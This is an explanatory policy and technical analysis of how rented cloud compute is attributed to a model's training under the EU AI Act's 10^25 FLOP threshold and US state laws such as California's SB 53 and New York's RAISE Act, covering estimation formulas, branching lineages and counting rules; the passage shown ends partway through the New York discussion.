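# Attributing rented cloud compute to a specific AI model's training

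## What is counted when a law counts a model's training compute?

Training compute is the total arithmetic that computers perform to produce an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Lawmakers in the EU and several US states use this total to determine which models place extra legal duties on their developers. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and the main US rules set the threshold at 10^26. Many developers train models on machines rented from a cloud provider, whose records list chips and hours for a customer's whole account. Attributing compute means working out how much of that use belongs to one model.

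A FLOP count is the total number of operations performed, which is different from a chip's speed in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which peaks at 312 trillion operations per second and so performs about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week at full speed. At that rate, a single A100 would need roughly a thousand years to perform 10^25 operations.

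The argument for using compute as a legal test is mostly practical. For a given training method, more computation tends to produce a more capable model, which can do more harm. A developer can estimate the figure before training begins, an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it, and because compute tracks cost, a high threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler make this case, but they call a compute threshold an initial filter that should bring a model to a regulator's attention, after which other tests should determine how dangerous it is. The European Commission also concedes in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that compute is an imperfect proxy, but adds that it combines model size and quantity of data into one number that developers can estimate fairly easily. The exact levels are judgement calls, because a low threshold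 catches harmless models, a high one misses risky ones, and the relation between compute and risk is very uncertain. State legislators have kept the figure of 10^26 from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The uses of compute

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. The input is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a forward pass, the computer combines the tokens with the parameters to produce an output, such as a guess at the next token. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the output. The computer then adjusts the parameters slightly and moves on to the next batch of data. The developer periodically saves a copy of the parameters, called a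 checkpoint, and can later use it to resume work after a crash or to train the model in a different direction.

Most models begin with pretraining, the large first run on a broad dataset. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this run takes weeks or months and, for leading models, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. It produces a base model with general abilities but little polish. Developers often follow it with continued pretraining, which gives an existing checkpoint more of the same broad kind of training, usually on a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset. Names for this step vary. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which describes an openly documented family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI, calls one such step midtraining and another long-context extension.

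The next stage is post-training. The developer trains the model on examples of good answers in supervised fine-tuning, and on pairs of better and worse answers in preference tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training material. It generates several attempts at a task, known as rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and the developer updates the parameters so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this takes so much compute because every update changes the model, so the old rollouts become out of date and the developer has to generate new ones. It collects measurements in which rollouts take up roughly 70% to over 90% of the time of a training step when the update has to wait for them. Scoring can also need its own hardware. *Thomson* (Chen,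 Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes training a large model for legal and tax work at Thomson Reuters, where a judging model kept 32 chips busy throughout reinforcement learning, in addition to the 208 and later 224 chips that did the training.

Models also produce data for other training stages. For example, a developer may have a model write worked solutions to mathematics problems and use this synthetic data in pretraining or fine-tuning. In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model, which is usually larger and stronger. Training the student can take little compute even when training the teacher took a lot. One of the main ways accounting rules can differ is in whether they count any of the teacher's compute toward the student's total.

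Much of the remaining work does not directly change the released parameters. Developers run ablations, which change one element of a training recipe to measure its effect, and evaluations, which test a model without altering it. Some training runs fail because the hardware crashes and the team loses the computation since the last checkpoint, or because the model stops improving and the team abandons it.

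These categories can be hard to separate. Ettinger and colleagues ran each post-training stage several times, with different learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and other settings, to keep the best result. The best run became a step in making the released model and the rest became experiments, but nobody could have known which was which while they were running.

### One pretraining run, many models

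Because a developer can start several runs from one checkpoint, the history of a model family has the shape of a tree. A released model's lineage is the part of that tree from which it descends, with the training that led from each checkpoint to the next. Suppose a developer spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and then goes three ways:

```
Pretraining (100)
├── fine-tuning (2) ── reinforcement learning (10) ── Model A, released
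├── reinforcement learning (15) ── Model B, released
└── fine-tuning (3) ── abandoned
```

The single-line total is the compute on the path from the start to one released model, which is 112 for Model A and 115 for Model B. The all-branches total is the compute for the shared pretraining run and everything built on it, which is 130 here. If the threshold is 120, neither model crosses it on the single-line total, but the family does on the all-branches total. Adding the two single-line totals gives 227, which counts the pretraining twice.

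Real model families can have many branches. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, all descended from one base model. Four are the base and the successive stages of the reasoning model, Think, which went through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and then reinforcement learning. The other nine are three stages of a chat model, Instruct, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base. A total that covered every branch would include all nine, although Think wasn't built from any of them.

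Training branches can also be merged. For the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, ran the last part of training three times on 50 billion tokens each, with the data in a different order each time, and averaged the parameters of the three results. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 merges two parallel midtraining runs. All the merged runs shaped the final parameters, so a single-line total has to include every one of them.

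Any choice about how much of a model's development to count involves a trade-off between a number that is easy to compute and one that is hard to game. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because the later stages are comparatively small and are repeated too often, by developers and by other firms downstream, for anyone to keep measuring them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count nearly everything a developer spends upstream of the final system, including discarded branches, because a narrow definition encourages developers to move work outside it. They exempt freely available resources and work done only to reduce risks to society. Because two models from one base may differ by only a little fine-tuning, they also suggest that lawmakers may prefer to regulate developers or model families instead of single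 models. Laws differ in what they count, and some don't specify it.

### Two ways to estimate the total

Developers do not usually count operations one by one. They estimate the total, either from the design of the model or from the hardware.

The design-based method rests on a simple observation. In a forward pass, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, since the computer has to work out both how the error depends on each layer's inputs and how it depends on the parameters. That makes 4 more, and 6 in all. For a model with P parameters trained on D tokens:

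C ≈ 6 × P × D

The European Commission applies this to a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, and gets 6 × 3.8 × 10^9 × 3.3 × 10^12, or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Where a model only generates or reads text, there is no backward pass and the cost falls to about 2PD. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) uses the same distinction to divide reinforcement learning into rollouts, updates and the scoring of rewards. Extended to the other uses of compute, it gives these rough costs:

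| Use of compute | FLOP per token | Whose parameters change |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning | 6P | The model's own |
| Reinforcement learning: generating rollouts | 2P | Nobody's |
| Reinforcement learning: scoring by a model with R parameters | 2R | Nobody's |
| Reinforcement learning: updating | 6P | The model's own |
| Synthetic data or distillation: output from a model with T parameters | 2T | Nobody's |
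| Evaluation | 2P | Nobody's |
| Ablation on a test model with Q parameters | 6Q | The test model's |

One of the formula's two well-known weaknesses concerns "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Many current models are of this type, and for them Chen and colleagues count only the active parameters in P. Their starting point, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, has 397 billion parameters, of which 17 billion are active, so using the full number would make the estimate about 23 times as large.

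6PD also omits the compute used by attention, the operation that relates each token to the earlier ones. This compute grows with the length of the text. In a standard design, the omitted compute as a fraction of the rest is roughly the text length in tokens divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token). For the largest OLMo 2, which has a width of 5,120, the fraction is about 7% for texts of 4,096 tokens and slightly over 100% for texts of 65,536. The Commission's footnote on this omission sets a condition that compares text length with the number of parameters instead of the width, and practically every model meets it.

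The hardware-based method starts from the machines. It multiplies the number of chips N, the time L in seconds, each chip's peak speed H in FLOP per second, and the utilisation U, which is the share of that peak that the job really achieves:

C = N × L × H × U

The Commission illustrates the calculation with "Model H", a language model with one billion parameters. The developer reported 370,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, where a GPU-hour is one chip in use for one hour. This figure is N × L, and equals 1.33 × 10^9 GPU-seconds. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and assumes 50% utilisation. The product is 6.59 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission gives as 6.5 × 10^23.

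Utilisation is the hardest of the four quantities for an outsider to know. If it were 30% instead of 50%, the total for Model H would be 4.0 × 10^23 operations. The chip's peak speed also depends on the number format. It is 989 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers and about twice that for 8-bit numbers.

The two methods can be compared using Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues pretrained the 32-billion-parameter version on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 H100s for about 9.5 days and 1,024 for another 35. The design-based formula gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP. At peak speed, the GPUs could have performed 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in the roughly 977,000 GPU-hours used. The implied utilisation is about 30%, including time lost to crashes and restarts. An estimate based only on the GPU-hours and the Commission's 50% utilisation figure would be 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, an error well beyond the 30% margin that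 the Commission allows.

Utilisation also varies between training stages. Chen and colleagues estimate 85% for continued pretraining, 66% for preference tuning, and 35% and 56% for two phases of reinforcement learning, with a spread of more than 16 percentage points around each of the last two. At these rates, their 87,842 GPU-hours come to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, excluding the original training of the Qwen model they started from. Assuming 30% utilisation throughout would give less than half that. The estimates deserve some caution, because Chen and colleagues carried them over from a smaller sister model and 85% is nearly three times what Olmo 3 seems to have achieved. But it is plausible that utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, because generating text token by token tends to leave a chip idle while it waits for data from memory. An hour of rollouts therefore usually contains fewer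 FLOP than an hour of pretraining, at the same price.

### What renting adds

Some developers own their machines, and others rent. A renter opens an account with a cloud provider and uses it to start machines, store files and receive bills. For a large training run, it will typically reserve a cluster, a block of chips with fast connections between them that the provider sets aside for weeks or months, and pay for the block whether or not the chips are busy. Providers usually bill by the GPU-hour. Ettinger and colleagues put a notional price of $2.75 million on their work, based on 1,024 chips for 56 days at a uniform rate of $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went to the base model and 9 to post-training, a division they could report because they had planned the runs.

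From outside, the account's total is easier to obtain than its division. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, observe that a customer's total use is an upper bound on any single workload within it. Sometimes the bound is enough. Those 1,024 chips could not have performed more than 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 56 days even at their 16-bit peak, so no run on them at that precision could have reached the EU's 10^25 by itself. (A model's cumulative total could still be higher, if its developer had done part of the work elsewhere or started from somebody else's checkpoint.)

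The bound no longer helps for an account ten times as large, which would contain about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 30% utilisation. A model that took nearly all of that compute would be over the EU threshold, but if a third went to ablations, abandoned branches and a second model, the same chips and hours may have produced no model over the threshold.

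## Which compute does the EU count toward a model's total?

In the EU, which compute counts toward a model's total depends on how one reads a few words in the AI Act. Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities when the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 FLOP. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The model then counts as one with systemic risk, and its developer has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Article 51 doesn't list the kinds of computation that belong to training.

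The Act's preamble goes a little further. Its text on the European Commission's *Recital 111* page includes all activities and methods "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Recitals are not binding on their own, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains, but courts and authorities use them to interpret a law's articles. Recital 111 makes it hard to argue that only computation that changes the model's parameters counts, because generating synthetic data does not change any model's parameters. It does not mention reinforcement learning, failed runs or scoring models. The Commission addressed some of these in an annex to its July 2025 guidelines, which is the most detailed official account of what to count.

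### Two meanings of training compute

The European Commission uses "training compute" in two senses, because the guidelines deal with more than one threshold. A lower threshold helps to decide whether a model is general-purpose at all, which brings lighter duties such as technical documentation and a copyright policy. The Commission's indicative test is training compute above 10^23 FLOP, together with an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. For models without systemic risk, training compute means only the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". To find out whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer has to use the wider cumulative total. (The main text of the guidelines refers readers to paragraphs 115 and 116 for these definitions, but they are in paragraphs 118 and 119.)

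Suppose a small developer uses 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^22 to have a larger model write some of the training data. The cumulative total is 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The narrower sense, on its natural reading, excludes the compute used to write the data, because it contributes only indirectly to parameter updates. That leaves 8 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the 10^23 threshold. A developer anywhere near 10^25 FLOP cannot use the smaller figure. Everything below concerns the cumulative total.

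### What a developer has to include

As a general rule, the Commission expects developers to count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. It declined to write an exhaustive list because training methods are too varied and change too quickly. Compute that directly contributes to parameter updates always counts. This includes pretraining, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and the update step of reinforcement learning.

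A developer must count the compute for the forward passes that generate synthetic data if the public cannot access that data. This includes data the developer later discards. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute for all 100, since it needed all 100 to find the 10.

Counting the compute used to generate discarded tokens can greatly increase a model's total. Suppose a teacher model with 200 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens and the developer keeps a tenth of them. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all the tokens takes 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fifth of the EU threshold. Counting only the kept tokens would give 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model with 50 billion parameters on the kept tokens takes 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, so generating all the tokens takes about 13 times as much compute as the training.

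Third, the total includes the compute that trained any existing parameters the developer reuses, whether by averaging or merging several models or by starting a new model from an old one's parameters. For example, all three parallel runs behind the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 would count. The annex does not specify how to count a base that merged models share. Counting it once is an interpretation, but it avoids counting the same operations twice.

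*Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) takes the same view of shared bases. Four outside experts wrote it to advise the Commission's research centre. It does not state the Commission's position, and the guidelines depart from its advice on several points. For example, a developer might combine ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into a single mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would by default use the largest of the ten figures, because combining models does not add up their abilities. The Commission's wording seems to require the sum, 10^26 FLOP.

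Erben and colleagues also disagreed with the Commission about synthetic data. They recommended excluding the compute used to generate any data that a developer could reuse for other models, partly because an auditor can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text or which model generated it. They acknowledged that recital 111 supports counting this compute, and the Commission followed the recital.

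### What a developer may leave out

The Commission also gives examples of compute that "need not be included", and warns that the list may change as technology evolves:

- **Public synthetic data.** A developer can ignore the cost of generating data that anyone can access, since it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.
- **Purely diagnostic work.** This covers evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour.
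- **Research that only taught people something.** The Commission's examples are exploratory projects that lead to more efficient training techniques, and failed experiments in synthetic data generation whose results the developer discards.
- **Training the parent models used in distillation.**
- **Training auxiliary models.** These include reward models, which score outputs, and value functions, which estimate during reinforcement learning how well an unfinished attempt is likely to score.
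- **Recomputed activations.** Activations are the intermediate results of a forward pass. To save memory, developers often discard them and calculate them again for the backward pass. Recomputing all of them adds roughly 2 FLOP per parameter per token to the usual 6, so a hardware-based estimate that includes this work would be about a third higher.

The reason given for excluding public synthetic data applies to a developer who downloads text from the internet and cannot know where it came from, but not to one who generated the data and then published it. Read literally, the exclusion covers both, so the developer in the example above could remove 2 × 10^24 FLOP from its total by releasing the dataset. It is unclear whether it would also have to release the discarded tokens, and by what date.

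The word "purely" also limits the exclusion for evaluations. If a developer runs its model on a set of test problems and later trains on the best answers, the test run is better interpreted as synthetic data generation. A cloud record would look the same in either case, because the treatment depends on a decision the developer makes after the run.

Lawyers have read the rule on distillation differently. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) states that a distilled or quantised version of a model carries the compute of the original, and so remains a general-purpose model if the original was one. For quantisation, which stores the same parameters with fewer digits, this fits the annex's rule on reused parameters. For distillation, it conflicts with the annex's express exclusion, at least where the student model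 starts with fresh parameters and belongs to a different developer. If the same developer made both models, the Commission's definition of a model, discussed below, offers another basis for the blog's conclusion.

### Hard cases

The annex doesn't mention rollouts, which can take up most of the time in a reinforcement learning run, but the natural interpretation is that they count. Developers rarely publish their rollouts, so the rule on non-public synthetic data applies to every rollout, including those the developer filters out. The general rule on compute that contributes to capabilities leads to the same result.

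Erben and colleagues would also count the games that AlphaGo Zero played against itself to learn the board game Go, because the games were tailored to the program's current state and would have been much less useful for training anything else. Generating one move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it about 10^11, so a total without the generated games would have missed over 99% of the compute. The imbalance is smaller in language models. A model with P parameters that generates four tokens for each one it trains on uses 8P FLOP on generation for every 6P on updates.

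The Commission excludes only the compute used to train a parent or reward model, not the compute used to run it. We interpret this to mean that the compute used to score rollouts with a reward model counts, as does the compute used to generate a student's training examples with a teacher model, unless those examples are public. Erben and colleagues recommend the same treatment for any teacher or preference model that stays fixed while the main model learns. When two models train each other, they would count the training compute of both. The Commission's exclusion for auxiliary models doesn't depend on whether the models train each other.

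A teacher model may also belong to another company. A developer who buys its outputs through an online interface usually doesn't know the teacher's size or what hardware it ran on. The annex makes no exception for data generated on other people's machines, so on a literal reading the developer has to estimate the compute used to generate the data and add it to the total. That compute would not appear as GPU-hours on the developer's own cloud account, so an attribution that starts from the account can be too low as well as too high.

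When a run crashes and resumes from its last checkpoint, the training up to that checkpoint clearly counts, because the final model inherits it. It is less clear whether the steps between the checkpoint and the crash count. They updated parameters, but those parameters were lost and the developer had to repeat the work. The best interpretation is that the lost steps need not count, since they contributed nothing to the finished model's capabilities. They differ from the 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example, which the developer needed in order to choose the other 10. In practice, the hardware-based method will tend to include lost steps anyway. Forty crashes that each lost half an hour of training would add only 1.4% to a 60-day run.

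If a developer abandons a failed pretraining run and starts again with new parameters, reusing nothing from the failed run, that run's compute appears to fall under the exclusion for research, because only people have learned from it. If the developer keeps a checkpoint and builds on it, the compute behind that checkpoint counts. The compute behind data that the failed model generated also counts if a later model trains on that data and the data is not public.

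The annex gives much less guidance when a developer runs one stage several times and keeps the best result, as Ettinger and colleagues did with the post-training of Olmo 3. By analogy with the 100 samples, all of the attempts should count, because the developer had to make them all to find the best one. But one could argue that the developer only learned from the discarded runs which settings work. Erben and colleagues would count only the final run. That seems the better interpretation of the annex, since it applies the argument about discarded samples only to synthetic data, but a regulator could reasonably disagree.

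### When later work belongs to the same model

All of these rules assume that one knows which model is being measured. The Commission accepts that the boundaries of a model are difficult to draw when developers distil, quantise and merge, and it responds with a deliberately broad definition. A model's lifecycle begins at the start of its "large pre-training run", the foundational run on a large amount of data that builds its general capabilities. Smaller experimental runs may come before it. Everything that the developer does downstream of that run, or has others do on its behalf, belongs to the same model, both before and after release. (If another company does the later work on its own account, it becomes the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original's training compute.)

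The rule stops a developer from calling each new version a separate model in order to restart the count. It doesn't say how to add up versions that developed side by side. Suppose a developer builds two products from one base:

```
Pretraining (8 × 10^24)
├── further training (1.5 × 10^24) ── Model A, released
└── further training (1.5 × 10^24) ── Model B, released
```

The single-line total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP for each product, just under the threshold. The all-branches total is 1.1 × 10^25, just over it.

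The wording of the lifecycle rule favours the larger figure. If A and B are one model, "its training" in Article 51(2) would naturally include the training of both. The Commission also tells developers to monitor compute throughout the model's lifecycle, which would make little sense if compute used after the first release never counted.

The smaller figure fits the threshold's purpose better. Compute is a proxy for capability, and the annex covers compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Training B added nothing to A's capabilities, and no single set of parameters took more than 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to produce. The Commission's explanation of what the lifecycle rule implies discusses documentation, copyright, summaries of training data and risk assessment, but does not mention adding up compute.

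The exclusion for distillation parents is further, though weak, evidence that the total does not always cover every branch. It applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", which could describe a case where A is the teacher for B. The lifecycle rule treats A and B as the same model, yet the developer may still leave out the compute spent on training A. But the phrase could also refer to a model that learns from its own earlier outputs.

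Neither reading is settled, and the annex contains no example with branches. Both readings give a total above the threshold if the developer does the two pieces of further training one after the other, because the second product's own training history then includes 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. They also do so if the developer averages the parameters of A and B, because the rule on merging counts both branches. A developer could therefore use the same chips for the same amount of work and end up on either side of the threshold, depending only on how it connected the checkpoints.

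The lifecycle rule is also in tension with recital 111, which refers to enhancing capabilities "prior to deployment". Suppose a developer releases a model at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP and later improves it with another 10^24. If deployment means the first release, the recital's total stays at 9.5 × 10^24. Under the guidelines, the developer has to keep counting, and the update takes the model past the threshold. The two can be reconciled by treating each update as a new deployment, so that all training up to that point counts as "prior to deployment". This is an interpretation, but it avoids exempting a model that changes greatly after its release.

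Neither text suggests that answering customers' questions counts as training. It is less clear whether that compute counts if the developer later trains on the answers, since they are non-public text from a model. Given the recital's word "intended", the better interpretation leaves it out, because the developer used it to serve customers and not to improve the model.

### Margins of error and number formats

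Developers may use any estimation method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. The Commission allows this margin because precise figures can be hard to obtain, especially before training ends, and expects developers to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties. The margin does not change the legal threshold. A developer who reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP may have used up to 1.17 × 10^25. Only a reported figure below about 7.7 × 10^24 rules out a true total above the threshold, and only one above about 1.4 × 10^25 guarantees it. The guidelines don't cover what follows if an honest estimate puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold. The two-branch example lies entirely within this band, so uncertainty about the measurement can be as important as uncertainty about the rule.

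A margin of 30% is also fairly tight, since Erben and colleagues found that hardware-based and design-based estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average across 23 cases. They proposed that developers report both estimates and that regulators take the geometric mean (the square root of their product), partly because a large gap between the two would be a sign that something was missing. The Commission requires only one method, so an official who receives a single figure has no second estimate to check it against.

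All operations count equally, whatever the precision of the numbers. Erben and colleagues write that, for a given number of operations, a model trained at high precision performs only marginally better than one trained at lower precision. But precision affects how many operations a rented chip can perform in an hour. Four million hours on H100 chips at 40% utilisation come to about 5.7 × 10^24 FLOP with 16-bit numbers and 1.1 × 10^25 with 8-bit numbers. The invoice for the chips would be the same in both cases, although the 16-bit run is well below the EU threshold and the 8-bit run is above it.

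### When the developer has to report

A developer cannot wait for the final compute count before notifying the European Commission. The text on the Commission's *Article 52* page requires notification without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". If the developer doesn't notify the Commission, the Commission can still designate the model.

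In its guidelines, the Commission says developers should first estimate a model's cumulative compute before a large pretraining run starts, because they have allocated their computing resources by then. A developer that rents would normally reserve its cluster as part of this allocation. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it doesn't, the developer has to keep tracking its actual and expected use, and notify the Commission if either passes the threshold.

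In the two-branch example, the interpretation of the lifecycle rule would matter before any training starts. A developer who plans both products from the outset expects a total of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP under the all-branches reading and has to notify the Commission immediately. Under the single-line reading, it only has to monitor its compute use. If it instead decides to build B after finishing A, the all-branches total passes the threshold a third of the way through B's training.

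The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and describe how the developer arrived at it. The Commission does not expressly ask for a breakdown by training stage. Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report the number and type of chips, the length of training, the expected utilisation and basic facts about the model's design. This information would help an outsider compare the declared total with a cloud provider's records. Under the guidelines, the description of the method may include some of it, but how much depends on the method the developer chose.

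A developer can also argue in its notification that the model, despite exceeding 10^25, lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Commission will consider how far the total exceeds the threshold, along with other evidence such as benchmark results, so the developer has a reason to calculate the total carefully even after conceding that it exceeds the threshold. The developer's obligations continue while the Commission considers the argument.

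### How firm the rules are

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. However, the Commission says it will base its enforcement on the guidelines' interpretation, subject to an assessment of each case. A developer who departs from the annex therefore risks a dispute with the regulator, but the court could still read Article 51 differently even if the developer follows it. The court is most likely to disagree with the lists of inclusions and exclusions where they go beyond the recital, for instance in the exemption for public synthetic data.

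The European Commission can withdraw or amend the guidelines, but the July 2025 version was still on its website in late August 2026. The threshold is also still 10^25 in the consolidated text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, which is current to 27 July 2026 and includes that year's amendments to the Act. Erben and colleagues had suggested raising it to 10^26 so that officials could concentrate on a manageable number of models. The Commission can change the figure by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without reopening the Act.

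Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these obligations, including with fines, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. The office expects those discussions to intensify and plans to use its formal powers where discussion proves insufficient. These private discussions may well produce the first answers to questions such as how to count two branches.

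## Which compute do US rules count, and where are they silent?

US law has no counterpart to the Commission's annex. California, New York and Illinois each define the models they regulate in two sentences, which name a few kinds of training and leave developers to work out what other compute counts.

California's definition came first, in Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's database of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". A foundation model is trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and usable for a wide range of tasks. The total "shall include" computing for "the original training run" and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material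 modifications" that the developer makes to a "preceding foundation model".

A company that trains such a model is a "frontier developer". It has to publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model and report serious safety incidents to the state. If the company and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, it also has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

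### Reading California's two sentences

The words "shall include" leave open whether the list is complete. Courts usually treat "include" as introducing examples, so computing that isn't on the list could still count if the developer used it to train the model. But courts also tend to interpret an open-ended list in light of its items, and everything on this list changes the model's parameters, so computing that doesn't might be excluded. The Act has no equivalent of recital 111, which includes synthetic data in the EU total, so whether most of the disputed uses count depends on how the Act's wording is interpreted.

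Rollouts are the easiest case. California's total includes computing "for" reinforcement learning, which a developer cannot do on a language model without generating rollouts, and the wording doesn't limit the count to the step that updates the parameters. This supports counting rollouts more directly than the EU annex does, where the same result depends on a rule about synthetic data. The wording also seems to cover running a reward model to score the rollouts. Training the reward model is less certain, because it is a separate model but a developer may have built it only for the main model's reinforcement learning. The EU annex expressly excludes this compute, but a developer shouldn't assume that California does too.

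Compute used to generate synthetic data is harder to classify. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, and one of the developer's older models, with 500 billion active parameters, generated 15 trillion tokens of the training data. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating them took 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. The new model's total is 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP if that compute counts and 9 × 10^25 if it doesn't.

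The Act is better read as excluding the compute used to generate training data. It describes a foundation model as "trained on a broad data set", which treats the data as an input to training, and a "training run" does not naturally include preparing that data. The main argument for counting this compute is that the developer generated the data for the run, so the compute was "for" the run as well. Excluding it also lets a developer lower its total by moving work from training into data generation.

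Whether computing work counts can also depend on what the developer calls it. In one common method, a model writes many answers to each problem and the developer fine-tunes it on the best ones. The chips do much the same work when they generate rollouts for reinforcement learning, which almost certainly count because the Act names reinforcement learning. Answers written for fine-tuning count only if generating examples is computing "for" fine-tuning, which is plausible but not certain. A developer just under the threshold would have a reason to describe the work as fine-tuning.

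The Act does not mention distillation. Training a teacher is normally neither the student's original run nor a modification of a model that came before the student, so the better reading excludes the teacher's training compute. But if the student starts from the teacher's parameters, the teacher is the "preceding foundation model", and the compute for its original training run counts. This happens when a developer makes a smaller model by removing parameters from a large one and then training what is left on the large model's outputs.

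Ablations on small test models also fall outside the natural meaning of the words, since the developer used that compute to train a different model. So does a failed pretraining run that the developer abandons before starting again with new parameters. The Act refers to "the original training run" in the singular, which makes it hard to add an earlier attempt. But steps lost in a crash probably do count, because California's wording depends on what computing the run took, and those steps were part of the run. This differs from the EU annex, which depends on whether compute contributed to the model's capabilities, since lost steps contributed nothing.

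Read literally, the second sentence has an odd effect on branches. Take the two-product family from the EU discussion at ten times the size:

```
Pretraining (8 × 10^25)
├── further training (1.5 × 10^25) ── Model A, released
└── further training (1.5 × 10^25) ── Model B, released
```

B's training is "subsequent fine-tuning" that the developer applied to a foundation model preceding A. On its own, the sentence could therefore add B's training to A's total, bringing it to 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP. But the sentence only explains the quantity of computing that a developer used to train a given model, and nobody used B's compute to train A. The single-line total of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP is the better reading, and it leaves both products below the threshold. The EU's lifecycle rule supports the larger figure, but California has no equivalent. The Act refers to "substantially modified" versions of a model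 only to decide when a developer must publish a new transparency report.

By the same argument, if a developer runs one stage several times and keeps the best result, only the run that led to the released model should count. If the developer averages the results instead, every run should count.

### Counting the operations

The Act also gives no method for counting the compute that clearly belongs in the total. Chips usually perform a multiplication and the addition that follows it as a single instruction. By convention this counts as two operations, as the 6PD formula assumes, but the Act doesn't adopt the convention. A developer that counted each instruction as one operation would halve its total.

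California's Act also doesn't specify whether to count recomputed activations, which the EU annex lets developers leave out. A literal count would include them, since the chips perform those operations during the training run. A model that needs 8 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula could reach about 1.07 × 10^26 if the developer recomputed every activation. The Act has no stated margin of error either, while the EU allows 30%.

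California's definition is clearer on number formats. It counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, whereas the EU states its threshold in floating-point operations alone. A developer therefore can't reduce its Californian total by training with low-precision integers. (Chips also use integer arithmetic for routine tasks such as finding data in memory. It would be strange to count this as training, but the text doesn't exclude it.)

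A developer can come under the Act before it finishes training, because the definition of a frontier developer includes anyone who has started to train a frontier model and "intends to use" enough computing to exceed the threshold. As in the EU, the planned total matters from the start. But the Act defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. A company that abandons a run halfway may therefore be a frontier developer without a frontier model, and most of the Act's duties would have no model to apply to.

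### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first took a different approach, in a bill it passed in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, combined the threshold of 10^26 operations with a cost of more than $100 million. It measured cost by the average published price of cloud computing in the US at the start of training. The cost covered only the "final training run" and expressly excluded experiments and failed attempts, but the bill had no such rule for the number of operations.

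Under the cost test, two models trained with the same number of operations could have had different legal status because of their number formats. At $2 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million with 16-bit numbers and $70 million with 8-bit numbers.

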